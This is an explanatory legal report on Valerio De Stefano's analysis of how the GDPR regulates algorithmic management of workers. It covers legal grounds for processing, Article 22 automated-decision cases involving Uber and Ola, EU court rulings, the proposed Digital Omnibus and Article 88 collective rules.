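# Valerio De Stefano on the GDPR and algorithmic management

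## What does the GDPR require of an employer who manages workers by algorithm?

Valerio De Stefano is a professor of labour law at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, where he has taught since January 2022. He studies software that directs, rates and disciplines workers. According to the school, he received his doctorate from Bocconi University in Milan in 2011, then spent three years as an officer of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, and was a research professor at KU Leuven in Belgium from 2017 to 2021.

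De Stefano assesses European data protection law in several texts, most of them co-written. In *Negotiating the algorithm* (2018), a working paper for the ILO, he complained that people debating automation counted the jobs that machines might destroy but gave little attention to the quality of the jobs that would remain. In 2021 he wrote with Simon Taes on collective bargaining over management software, and in 2022 he and Antonio Aloisi published the book *Your Boss Is an Algorithm*. He and Mathias Wouters of KU Leuven closely examine the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, in *AI and digital tools in workplace management and evaluation* (2022), a study for the European Parliament. The latest text is *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, an article he wrote with Aloisi, dated 30 November 2026.

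Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without AI, to assign, monitor, rate, pay or discipline workers. *Negotiating the algorithm*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post by De Stefano with the same title as the ILO paper, gives two standard examples. In an Amazon warehouse, a scanner directs the picker to the next item, sets the number of seconds for reaching it and counts the items picked per hour. On a delivery platform, an app assigns each order to a rider and scores riders on speed and customer ratings, and a bad score can lead to exclusion from the platform. Software is also used to schedule shifts. De Stefano and Wouters describe Percolata, a product for shops whose maker claims to combine sensor data with sales per employee to find the ideal crew for every fifteen minutes of the day. Good sellers allegedly get more hours. These practices are no longer confined to platforms. Aloisi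 and De Stefano cite a Eurobarometer survey of October 2026 in which 42 per cent of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU reported using AI or algorithmic management, and 36 per cent named performance monitoring among their current uses.

All these systems need information about people, so they fall under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which has applied since May 2018. Personal data are any information relating to a person who is or can be identified. That person, here the worker, is the data subject. The controller, here the employer or platform, is the body that decides why and how to use the data. "Processing" covers nearly anything a controller might do with the data, from collecting them to deleting them.

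De Stefano and Wouters point out that the definition of personal data covers most of what a personnel department handles, because software that ranks performance usually has to identify the workers it ranks. Replacing names with staff numbers does not exempt the employer, since such "pseudonymised" data still count as personal if someone can link the number back to the person. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to revise the definition for pseudonymised data, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. Member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the present definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, but they still have to negotiate with the Parliament, so the law may change. An employer who holds both the staff number and the name would probably gain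 little even if the revision were adopted.

### Finding a legal ground

A controller may process personal data only on a legal ground in Article 6. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 6* lists six: consent, necessity for a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interests that the data subject's interests or rights do not override. For a private employer, the argument is mostly about consent, contract and legitimate interests.

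An employer usually cannot rely on workers' consent to process their data. Recital 43, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, rules out consent where there is a "clear imbalance" between data subject and controller. The wording, as given in activeMind.legal's *Recital 43*, mentions public authorities in particular but not employers. The Article 29 Working Party applied the principle to the workplace. This body issued guidance on EU data protection law and was made up of data protection authorities, the national bodies that supervise and enforce the GDPR. It reasoned that an employee who refuses consent may suffer for it, or may reasonably fear to, above all where the employer wants to track behaviour over time, and that consent under that pressure "is not and cannot be freely given".

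De Stefano and Wouters extend this reasoning to jobseekers. An applicant who objects to a video interview scored by software has good reason to expect rejection, and sometimes the software is the only way to apply. They accept that in rare cases an employee is free to refuse, but even then the consent has to be specific and informed. The employer also can't solve the problem by writing consent into the employment contract. Under the same recital, consent is presumed invalid if the contract depends on it and the processing is not necessary for the contract. The employer can therefore rarely rely on consent and has to justify the system itself.

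An employer may also process data when this is "necessary for the performance of a contract" with the data subject. Paying wages, for example, requires knowing where to send them. An employment contract also requires some managerial control, but De Stefano and Wouters argue that the right to supervise workers does not make intrusive AI surveillance necessary, and that an AI system will be necessary for the contract only in exceptional cases. They apply the same reasoning to legal obligations. An employer's duty to keep staff safe can justify some processing, but the employer would have to show that the duty requires an AI tool, and generally it will not.

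The remaining legal ground is legitimate interests, which is the most flexible and the one employers will often invoke. The employer must first have a real interest, such as running the payroll, pursuing a diversity policy or instructing the workforce. The processing must be necessary for that interest, and it must be fair, proportionate and transparent. The employer's interest must then be balanced against the worker's, which includes assessing the worker's fundamental rights. De Stefano and Wouters adopt the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor's formula that there is no legal ground if the disadvantages to the data subjects outweigh the benefits of the application.

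Keystroke logging is their test case, together with software that captures the employee's screen. Following the labour lawyer Jeremias Adams-Prassl, they conclude that both practices fail. They give the verdict in one sentence, but the reasoning is not hard to supply. An employer whose staff work from home has a legitimate interest in knowing that they are working. It could usually find out by looking at the work they deliver, so the necessity of the log is already doubtful. On the other side of the balance is a record of every key the employee presses, including passwords and private messages. As a general rule this seems right to me only for routine monitoring;

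 a bank that logs one terminal for a week because it suspects fraud is in a different position from a company that logs everybody all the time, and a balancing test has to be able to tell the two apart.

The tests of necessity and balance are therefore hardest to meet for the most intrusive tools. Milder tools can pass, and De Stefano and Wouters expect some recruitment software to do so. They do not think the GDPR unduly restricts employers' use of AI.

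### Limits on lawful processing

Even an employer with a legal ground for processing data must respect purpose limitation, under which a controller may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not later process them in a way incompatible with those purposes. Much of data analytics instead involves collecting everything first and looking for uses later. Such reuse can still be lawful. De Stefano and Wouters, again following Sartor, judge it by how far the new purpose is from the old one, whether the data subjects would expect the reuse, how it affects them, and what safeguards the controller has adopted.

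Data minimisation allows the controller to collect only the data that the purpose requires, and to keep them only as long as necessary. A recruiter who gathers everything online about an applicant will collect much that is irrelevant to their aptitude for the job. Wearable devices raise the same problem because they record far more than most purposes need. A separate principle of accuracy requires the controller to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are wrong.

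The GDPR gives some data stronger protection. Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data* (2016), prohibits in principle processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, as well as data on health, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. The many exemptions include explicit consent, which at work is open to the objection above, and data that the person has manifestly made public. Wearables often produce health data, which makes their use in personnel analytics even more doubtful.

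An applicant's CV might mention a post as trustee of a charity for deaf people, and an employer might infer from this that the applicant is deaf. According to an analysis by Aislinn Kelly-Lyth that De Stefano and Wouters quote, that does not make the CV sensitive data. In 2022, De Stefano and Wouters left open how far Article 9 stops an employer from combining proxies like this one to infer what it may not ask. The answer matters a good deal for software that looks for patterns in large amounts of ordinary data.

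### The worker's rights

Besides these rules, which bind the employer whether or not any worker complains, the GDPR gives workers rights against the employer as data controller. Under Article 15, they can ask for access to their personal data and for information about the processing. The employer must also give them some information without being asked, and the Working Party expects controllers to state the most important consequences of the processing in unambiguous language. Where a decision is automated, the worker should get "meaningful information about the logic involved". It was unclear how much that covered when De Stefano and Wouters wrote, but they had no doubt that employers must give workers extensive insight.

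A worker who has that information can demand that the employer correct inaccurate data (Article 16), ask for erasure where there is a legitimate reason (Article 17), or have the employer restrict the processing instead (Article 18). De Stefano and Wouters regard access as an enabling right because the others depend on it. A warehouse worker whose scanner wrongly recorded twenty idle minutes cannot have the entry corrected without knowing that it exists. On their reading, the explanation has to be good enough for the worker to judge whether the reasons behind an outcome were lawful.

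Article 21 gives workers a right to object when the employer relies on legitimate interests as its legal ground for processing their data. Even if the employer's interests outweigh those of the workforce as a whole, an individual can object on grounds relating to his or her own situation, and the employer must then show compelling legitimate grounds for continuing. Since consent usually fails as a legal ground and contractual necessity is narrow, employers will often have to rely on legitimate interests and will therefore be subject to this right.

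### A resignation score, step by step

Some employers use software to predict which employees will resign. IBM claims that its Watson system did this consistently, and the system reportedly saved the company $300 million. De Stefano and Wouters doubt that many other businesses could do the same, since most may lack the data for accurate predictions.

An employer that tries anyway could start from what the management scholar Paul Leonardi calls digital exhaust, the traces people leave when they work on computers, such as the time an employee logs in, the minutes spent in a company portal, or the seconds of talk in a video meeting. Each trace means little by itself, but several months of them, compared with colleagues' traces, might yield an estimate such as a 70 per cent chance that the employee leaves within the year.

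The log-in times are plainly personal data. The score is less obviously so, because the employee never supplied it and it concerns something that has not happened. De Stefano and Wouters hold that such inferred data are personal data too. They agree with Sartor and a European Parliament resolution of March 2021, and they cite the Working Party's guidance that the rights to rectification and erasure cover both the score and the data used to produce it. They cite 2019 work by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt for the opposing view. If the score fell outside the definition, an employee could have a wrong log-in time corrected but would have no rights over the score the manager looks at. Neither the resolution nor the guidance binds a court, but a score attached to a named employee fits the words "any information relating to" a person fairly easily.

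The employer needs a legal ground for predicting which employees will leave. Consent fails because employees are rarely free to refuse their employer. The contract doesn't provide a ground either, since both sides can perform it without predicting when it will end. The employer will therefore rely on its legitimate interest in keeping experienced staff, and must show that the score is necessary for that purpose. An inaccurate score is hardly necessary, so doubts about its accuracy are also doubts about its legality. The employer's interest must then be weighed against the employee's, and the result depends heavily on how the score is used. It does little harm if it prompts a manager to offer the employee better hours, but a lot if the employee unknowingly loses a promotion because of it.

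Purpose limitation is probably the biggest obstacle to predicting resignations. If the employer collected log-in times to secure its network, predicting resignations is a distant purpose that few employees would expect. Data minimisation requires the employer to justify each input, such as how many seconds an employee talks in meetings. Sick leave might improve the prediction, but it is health data, and Article 9 restricts its use. An employer that left out union membership might still pick it up through a proxy, which leads back to the question De Stefano and Wouters left open.

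The employee can ask for the inputs and the score, and she can have a false log-in time corrected. The score is harder to correct, because a forecast that she is 70 per cent likely to leave is not proved wrong if she stays. It may be more practical to challenge the inputs or demand erasure. She can also object on grounds specific to her situation, for instance that she logs in late because she takes a child to school. If the score alone decided her promotion, Article 22, on solely automated decisions, might also apply.

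An employer could perhaps meet these requirements with a modest version that has few inputs, is openly disclosed and is used only to retain workers. A version that uses all the data workers leave in the system looks very hard to defend.

The GDPR protects data subjects, so the rights in the example apply to a self-employed courier as much as to an employee. De Stefano and Wouters stress that the argument about consent also applies, because the imbalance is just as clear between a platform and a courier, and between many businesses and their nominal contractors. The Working Party also meant its guidance on data at work to cover people without employment contracts. This matters a great deal to platform workers, because platforms often classify them as self-employed, which keeps them outside much of labour law.

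De Stefano and Wouters judge the GDPR favourably overall, provided that it is enforced. They call its principles an "essential framework" for reducing the harm that AI can do at work, and they see nothing in it that prevents an employer from introducing such tools with care. But they call enforcement "the real challenge". The employer chooses the legal ground, balances the competing interests and decides which data are necessary, and no one else may ever check these decisions unless a worker complains or an authority investigates.

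## When can a worker use Article 22 against an automated decision?

Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Most of the GDPR governs what employers may do with data, while this article governs the resulting decisions. De Stefano and Wouters consider it highly relevant to work, but the first cases on it disappointed them. The article sets a series of tests, and it does not protect a worker who fails any of the first three.

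### The tests in order

The worker has to identify a decision. This is easy if an app has blocked a courier's account, but harder with a score that a manager reads weeks later, such as the resignation score described above, because the manager seems to make the decision.

The decision must also be solely automated, meaning that no person had a meaningful part in it. An employer could try to avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve", so the Article 29 Working Party set a standard for human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result does not count. The standard is less helpful when a manager reads forty recommendations a day and overrules one a month.

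The decision must also have legal or "similarly significant" effects on the worker. Dismissal has legal effects because it ends a contract. The Working Party admitted that it could not say precisely where "similarly significant" effects begin, but its examples include decisions that deny someone a job opportunity or put them at a serious disadvantage.

Even a solely automated decision with serious effects is lawful if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Employers can rarely rely on a worker's consent, for the reasons given earlier. The contract exception is a greater threat to workers, because the employment contract may justify fully automated decisions, as De Stefano and Wouters warn, following the labour lawyer Frank Hendrickx. One of the Working Party's examples is a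 firm that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and may need software to draw up the shortlist.

An employer who relies on contract or consent must still let the worker obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data also require explicit consent or a substantial public interest. A worker who passes the first three tests may therefore still be subject to an automated decision. If the contract exception applies, the worker gets a review by someone who can change the outcome.

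### The Uber and Ola judgments of March 2021

*The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) discusses three cases that drivers brought against Uber and Ola, a competing ride-hailing company. The Amsterdam District Court ruled on them on 11 March 2021. In two of the cases, the drivers wanted evidence that they were employees, which depends partly on how much the software controls them, so they asked for their data and an explanation of the algorithms. In the third, drivers challenged the loss of their Uber accounts. The right of access includes an explanation of the logic behind an automated decision, but the court granted one only for decisions that fall under Article 22. The drivers therefore had to meet the tests above even to learn how the software worked.

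One Uber case (ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2021:1020) concerned the systems that match drivers with passengers and set fares in advance. The court accepted that these systems influence the performance of the contract between Uber and a driver. But it held that the drivers had not shown legal or similarly significant effects, so Uber owed them no explanation. This result is awkward because matching and pricing largely determine a driver's weekly earnings, but through hundreds of small choices, and Article 22 covers only decisions that have such effects.

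Against Ola (ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2021:1019), the drivers failed for the same reason on their earnings profiles, the detection of irregularities and the allocation of trips. They won on automatic deductions, which Ola's system made without human review when it classed a ride as invalid. According to UK Human Rights Blog (2021), this finding concerned one driver's earnings. The court held that such a penalty significantly affects a driver because it affects the driver's rights under the agreement with Ola. It ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision, so that the drivers could check whether the decision was correct and lawful. Gellert and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which a court in Europe had recognised such a right to an explanation.

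Even in 2021, a worker could meet the test in Article 22 where software deducted an identifiable sum, as in the Ola case. De Stefano and Wouters do not mention these deductions. They write that the workers in these cases gained little beyond some insight into their personal data and its use, which is too pessimistic about Ola.

The deactivation case (ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2021:1018) was mostly about the word "solely". Uber said that its software only flags possible fraud and that an Operational Risk team then decides. Two team members had to agree, according to the case summary in WageIndicator's *March 2021*. The drivers did not contest this, and under Dutch civil procedure a court treats an uncontested statement as proven. The court therefore found that people had made the decisions, and it refused the drivers' request for an explanation.

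Uber's system did suspend an account automatically, as soon as it raised a fraud alert. Nobody disputed this, but the court held that the suspension did not significantly affect the driver. De Stefano and Wouters call this holding questionable in view of the Working Party's guidance, and it is hard to defend because drivers cannot earn while they are locked out of their accounts.

De Stefano and Wouters are most troubled by the defence that a human was "in the loop", which they call a "gutting limitation" on Article 22. The platform knows who reviewed what and for how long, but the driver usually does not. Some scholars argue that any human intervention at all takes a decision outside the article, although others dispute this. If the first view is right, a company could neutralise the right by employing what De Stefano and Wouters call a "straw man".

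Much depended on the platform's evidence. Two weeks earlier, on 24 February 2021, the same court had found that Uber dismissed six drivers by solely automated means and ordered their reinstatement, according to ITV's *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021). Uber had not appeared, so the court gave a default judgment without hearing evidence about a risk team.

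### What later rulings changed

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided largely for the drivers in all three cases. According to Ponce Del Castillo (2023) in *Regulating algorithmic management in the Platform Work Directive*, Uber could not sufficiently prove that a person had really intervened in the deactivations or investigated effectively after the fraud signal. The risk team in Krakow had not even heard the drivers, and the court dismissed the team's review as a "symbolic act".

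This directly addresses the fear of the straw man. It also helps workers with proof. The drivers lost in 2021 because they had not contested Uber's account of its own procedure, but Uber lost in 2023 because it could not substantiate that account.

The appeal court also ruled that a company must disclose the factors it considered and their weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Uber and Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets, but the court held that secrecy could not justify withholding everything. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three rulings, calls them a partial victory. The drivers had asked about matching, fares and fraud scores, and the court granted most of their requests, though it turned one driver down. Since the court confined the right to an explanation to Article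 22 decisions, it must have accepted that such systems can affect drivers significantly, which the lower court had denied.

Metikoš objects to that limit, because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. In 2020, the Austrian data protection authority ordered an explanation in such a case. Uber failed to comply after workers won the explanation in court, and in October 2023 a court in Amsterdam ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

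In SCHUFA (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 on what counts as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a woman's credit score, and the lender then refused her a loan. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in making, carrying out or ending a contract. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, although the article is worded only as a right.

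A software company that scores job applicants for employers is in much the same position as SCHUFA. If recruiters rely heavily on the score, the applicant can probably treat the scoring as the decision, even though a recruiter sends the rejection. It is less clear whether the ruling covers an employer that scores its own staff. The Court wanted to prevent a gap in which the lender takes the decision but only the agency knows the logic behind the score. An employer with its own software takes the decision and knows the logic, so it could argue that the ruling doesn't apply. The Court also did not say how much a decision must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. Adams-Prassl (2025), in *Should we ban automated decisions?*, finds that national courts and authorities contradict each other on when a decision is solely automated, and thinks that SCHUFA has added to the confusion.

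In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract of about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles applied to her data. A complex formula would not be sufficient, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. For a courier, that could mean learning that a rating of 4.7 instead of 4.5 would have kept the account open. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must submit it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The ruling removes much of the uncertainty about "meaningful information" that De Stefano and Wouters reported in 2022.

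In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers over suspected fraud and low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French authority that cooperated in the case, cites a "complete absence of human intervention" and treats the loss of income during a block as a significant effect. That contradicts the Amsterdam District Court's 2021 ruling on temporary suspensions. Uber has stopped the practice, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, but it has appealed. It maintains that its policies include human reviews, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

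The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR so far, and it makes it much harder to argue that Article 22 has no practical effect. But if the authority has its facts right, this is an easy case, because nobody reviewed the decisions. The courts have dealt with decisions that had no human review or only a sham one, but they have said little about qualified people who do review decisions but are too busy to disagree with them. The contract exception that De Stefano and Wouters worried about also remains. The French complaint dates from 2020, so the drivers waited six years for a decision that is still not final.

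### A human in command

De Stefano wants more than Article 22 offers. In *Negotiating the algorithm* he argued for a "human-in-command" approach, under which people would review any managerial decision that software suggests and would have to be free to depart from its advice. They and their organisation would remain legally accountable for the decision, even if they followed the software. It would no longer matter whether a decision was "solely" automated, because the duty to review would cover recommendations too.

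The obvious difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. De Stefano and Wouters warn that businesses may trust AI "disproportionately and unwarrantedly", and they expect its findings to directly influence managers' decisions. They consider data on staff easy to collect but much harder to interpret, especially if nobody is allowed to correct the system's inferences.

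A manager's incentives probably make the bias worse. A manager who wrongly overrules a fraud alert will have to explain why, while one who follows it can blame the software. De Stefano's accountability rule would remove that excuse, which is a good reason to want it. It would do less about workload, because a reviewer with two minutes per case will mostly agree with the software even when held accountable.

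Jeremias Adams-Prassl, whose verdict on keystroke logging De Stefano and Wouters adopt, doubts that there should be a general right to a human decision. He argues that a single rule for credit, healthcare, public services and employment will be either too abstract to apply consistently or too detailed to fit every setting. He also thinks legislators misunderstood the technical research on humans in the loop. That research does not support an outright ban, and in some circumstances human intervention makes decisions worse. He cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the "MABA-MABA trap", the assumption that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both, when it may combine their weaknesses. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

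De Stefano would replace Article 22's general ban with rules for particular decisions. The law could forbid employers from automating dismissals, as the Platform Work Directive does for platforms. For other decisions, people could help shape the system before it is introduced, challenge individual results afterwards, and regularly review its overall effects.

De Stefano and Adams-Prassl both want a person to decide on dismissals. They disagree about routine decisions, where Adams-Prassl's position seems stronger. A warehouse may assign thousands of tasks in a shift, and a supervisor who had to approve each one would approve them all. If the targets are too high, someone has to change them rather than review each task. Automation bias also supports his position, because each review becomes less useful as the number of decisions a person has to review grows.

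Accountability alone does not establish De Stefano's case for human review, because the law can hold an employer liable for an automated decision that no person reviewed. The better argument is that a person can find out things that are not in the data. The Krakow team could have asked a driver why a trip looked odd, and the answer might have cleared the driver. An employer has time for that conversation before ending someone's livelihood, but not before assigning the next parcel.

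### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new text would replace the phrase about a right with a rule that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects may be solely automated "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. This change fits the Court's reading in SCHUFA and, on its own, would do workers little harm.

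The change to the contract exception matters more. Under the proposed wording, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present a worker can argue that automation is not necessary because a manager could have made the decision, as managers did for decades. The new wording would remove that argument. The commentary in Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* predicts that employers would come to automate decisions routinely. Workers would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, so a dismissed worker could still demand a review, but only after the dismissal.

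The same package would revise the definition of personal data so that information is not personal for a company that cannot itself identify the individual by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if another company can. *Everywhere at Once* warns that an AI supplier could then train management software on data from an employer's staff without applying the GDPR. The change might also make SCHUFA less useful to workers, because a supplier that scores them by staff number without knowing their names could argue that it processes no personal data and so takes no decision under Article 22.

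None of this was law in December 2026, because the member states still had to negotiate with the Parliament. They want to keep the present definition. The present Article 22 applies until a new text enters into force, and a worker can still argue that a human could have taken the decision.

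## What do Article 88 and the GDPR's other collective provisions add?

The rights described so far belong to individuals. A courier who loses access to an account has to ask for an explanation personally, and may have to sue a company that knows far more about the system. A few GDPR provisions give a role to those who represent workers as a group. Article 88 allows special rules on employees' data, including rules in collective agreements. Article 80(2) allows states to let unions bring complaints on their own initiative. Article 35(9) requires employers to seek the views of workers' representatives on risky systems, though only "where appropriate".

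### A power that states may leave unused

Article 88(1) allows member states to adopt more specific rules on data processing in employment, by law or through collective agreements. Article 88(2) requires those rules to include "suitable and specific measures" to safeguard workers' dignity, legitimate interests and fundamental rights, with particular regard to transparency, data transfers within a group of companies, and workplace monitoring systems.

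Article 88 itself contains no such rules. It does not forbid keystroke logging or limit how long an employer may keep a performance score. Where nobody has used it, workers have only the general GDPR, and their government has broken no obligation. Gaudio and Nogarede recount in *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond* (2025) that earlier attempts at a common EU law on workers' data had failed for lack of agreement. Their study covers ten member states and was published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

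De Stefano approached Article 88 through human rights in a 2018 paper for the ILO. The paper discusses *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, a 2017 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights about a man dismissed for using the internet privately at work, after his employer had accessed his messages. The judges accepted that employers may monitor staff, but only proportionately. They asked whether the employer had warned staff, had a legitimate reason and could have used a less intrusive method, and they distinguished reading messages from recording that someone had sent them. De Stefano presented Article 88 as "further guidance" for EU countries to draw on when writing or updating labour rules on monitoring. The GDPR had only just begun to apply, so he was describing what states might do.

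Four years later, De Stefano and Wouters called Article 88 "massively underutilised". They recalled that in 2018 the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that includes employers and unions, had described it as "genuine leverage that the states and social partners must use", advice that hardly anyone had followed. They recommend that the EU press states to use the article and encourage collective bargaining over data, and mention that an agreement could, for example, create joint data protection committees.

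### What the Court of Justice requires

The EU Court of Justice has since decided two German cases on what these rules must contain. The first began in 2020, when the education minister of Hesse allowed pupils to follow lessons live by video during the pandemic, according to the Court's press release, *Live streaming by videoconference of classes in state school education* (2023). The ministry did not ask for the teachers' express consent, and their staff council took it to court. The resulting judgment, *Hauptpersonalrat der Lehrerinnen und Lehrer beim Hessischen Kultusministerium* (C-34/21, 2023), depended on whether a general clause in Hessian law counted as a "more specific" rule.

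According to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU clarifies notion of more specific rules*, the judgment means that a national rule is "more specific" only if its content is particular to employment and distinct from the GDPR's general rules. A state therefore cannot merely repeat the regulation. For instance, a clause that permits any processing the employment relationship requires adds little to Article 6, which already permits processing that a contract requires.

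The Court left it to the German judges to decide whether Hesse's clause complied with Article 88 and, in principle, to disregard it if it did not. Disregarding the clause would not automatically make the video lessons unlawful. The law firm Wiggin explains that the judges would then have to consider whether another article of the GDPR, such as the one on tasks in the public interest, could support the clause. The ruling also cast doubt on Section 26 of the Federal Data Protection Act, the main federal provision on employees' data, which has almost the same wording. Germany's Federal Labour Court had considered Section 26 "manifestly" compatible with Article 88, according to another law firm, Härting. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, within days of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection authority called for a federal law on employees' data.

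The second case, the CJEU's *MK v K GmbH* (C-65/23, 2024), concerned an agreement between an employer and its works council, the body that represents staff inside a German company. The agreement covered Workday, software that the company was introducing. German law allows such an agreement to be the legal basis for processing employees' data. An employee who chaired the works council argued that the processing was nevertheless unlawful and claimed €3,000 in damages, according to CMS's *European Court of Justice*. Until then, German labour courts had given employers and works councils some freedom to depart from the GDPR's requirements.

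The Court of Justice rejected that freedom. An agreement under Article 88 must also comply with the GDPR's general principles, its list of legal grounds and its restrictions on sensitive data. LexBlog reports that national courts may review the whole agreement and need not defer to the parties' judgement. If a works council agreed that a warehouse could keep records of every picker's idle seconds for ten years, the agreement would still breach the data minimisation principle.

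This second ruling mostly serves De Stefano's aims. A weak works council may be no freer to refuse an employer than a single worker is. If its agreement could legalise intrusive monitoring, employers could get around the rule on consent. Gaudio and Nogarede also read the two judgments as confirming that the GDPR sets a minimum which national rules may exceed. The Court has left room for the more protective rules De Stefano wants.

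The ruling gives employers less reason to negotiate with unions and works councils, because a signed agreement is now a less secure legal basis. The effect is limited in Germany, where works councils have separate rights over monitoring technology and employers often need their agreement anyway. It could be greater in countries where bargaining over software is voluntary.

The ruling on Hesse is harder to judge. It usefully stops governments from presenting a copy of the GDPR as special protection for workers. But a government that now has to write real rules on monitoring may prefer to write none, and the Court cannot force it to write any. By the Court's test, Article 88 had probably been used even less by 2022 than De Stefano and Wouters supposed, since clauses that repeat the regulation would not count.

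In *Labour Law, Technology, and the Attack on the Rules-Based-Order* (April 2026), De Stefano still described Article 88 as an "opening" for labour law and collective agreements. He also proposed an approach that does not depend on national governments, in which courts and authorities could interpret the GDPR's vague terms, such as fairness and proportionality, in light of the Platform Work Directive. That directive regulates algorithmic management on digital labour platforms. It forbids platforms from processing data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, and from predicting whether someone will join a union or strike. De Stefano argues that a practice that is disproportionate under the directive cannot plausibly be proportionate under the GDPR.

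An employer could object that the EU legislature chose to ban these practices only on platforms and left other workers to the general balancing test. This is a serious objection to extending the whole directive to those workers. It is weaker against the particular bans De Stefano mentions, because software that guesses whether someone is about to join a union is no less intrusive in an office than on a delivery app.

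### What Germany, Spain and Italy have done

Germany has both kinds of rule that Article 88 allows, a federal clause on employees' data and many works agreements, and the two rulings have cast doubt on both. Separately, a 2021 reform of German labour law clarified that works councils' rights also apply when AI takes or supports key employment decisions, and made it easier for councils to bring in a technical expert at the employer's expense. But only around 45 per cent of German workers have a works council, according to Gaudio and Nogarede.

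Spain (since 2021) and Italy (since 2022) require employers to disclose the logic and effects of algorithmic management systems to workers' representatives as well as to workers. Both rules are part of labour law, and they are the kind of employment-specific safeguard that Article 88 provides for, whether or not a court would classify them under it. The Spanish rule lets representatives ask which parameters the employer applies to everyone, so they can find patterns that no single rider could see by asking, under the GDPR, how a system used her own data.

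Unions have enforced these rights. In July 2025 Spain's National Court held that a company had violated trade union freedom by not informing representatives about its algorithms, in a case brought by delegates of the union CGT. In Italy, the union CGIL has successfully sued platform companies under the new rules. By contrast, Gaudio and Nogarede find that Ireland gives workers' representatives no significant role in data processing.

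### Why authorities cannot do it alone

De Stefano and Wouters think data protection authorities can do only a small part of the work of enforcing data rights. They cite the European Parliament, which in March 2021 complained of "uneven and sometimes non-existent enforcement" and considered the authorities short of staff and money. Very few authorities had made employment a priority, with France and Italy among the exceptions. Even if others followed, De Stefano and Wouters consider it unrealistic to expect them to enforce the GDPR at work on a large scale.

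The study's two examples come from those two countries. In 2021 the French authority fined RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, €400,000. RATP had recorded how many days individual employees spent on strike, in files used for decisions about their careers. The total number of days absent would have been enough, so the separate count breached data minimisation. Applying the rule removed information that could have hurt strikers' chances of promotion.

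In the same year, the Italian authority fined a food-delivery platform owned by Glovo €2.6 million for alleged violations linked partly to algorithmic discrimination. The decision was a landmark because few authorities had looked at management software. Gaudio and Nogarede note that a later ruling partly overturned it because the fine was excessive. The dispute reached Italy's highest civil court in 2023.

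Their survey suggests that such cases remain rare. National experts in ten countries examined the authorities' work up to the end of 2024 and, in most countries, court cases up to September 2025. Most decisions concerned older issues such as cameras, work email, company vehicle tracking and unanswered access requests. Outside the platform economy, the experts found very little on algorithmic management or Article 22. In Bavaria, the authority received fewer than five complaints per 100,000 workers in 2024.

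Gaudio and Nogarede doubt that a low number of complaints means employers mostly obey the law. They have some evidence from an OECD survey, in which 69 per cent of managers at EU firms said that their algorithmic systems processed no personal data of workers. Software that assigns or rates named people can hardly work without such data, so many of these firms probably misunderstand the law or under-report what they do.

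Enforcement also depends heavily on the country. France fined Amazon €32 million over performance management in its warehouses, while a German court overturned action by the authority of Lower Saxony against similar Amazon systems. The Austrian authority, short of resources, has found ways to close cases quickly, such as dropping proceedings once an employer belatedly complies. No authority in the study publishes detailed statistics on workplace cases, so nobody can tell how many complaints lead to a decision. The €825 million fine on Uber in August 2026 shows how much an authority can do when it pursues a case, though this was another platform case.

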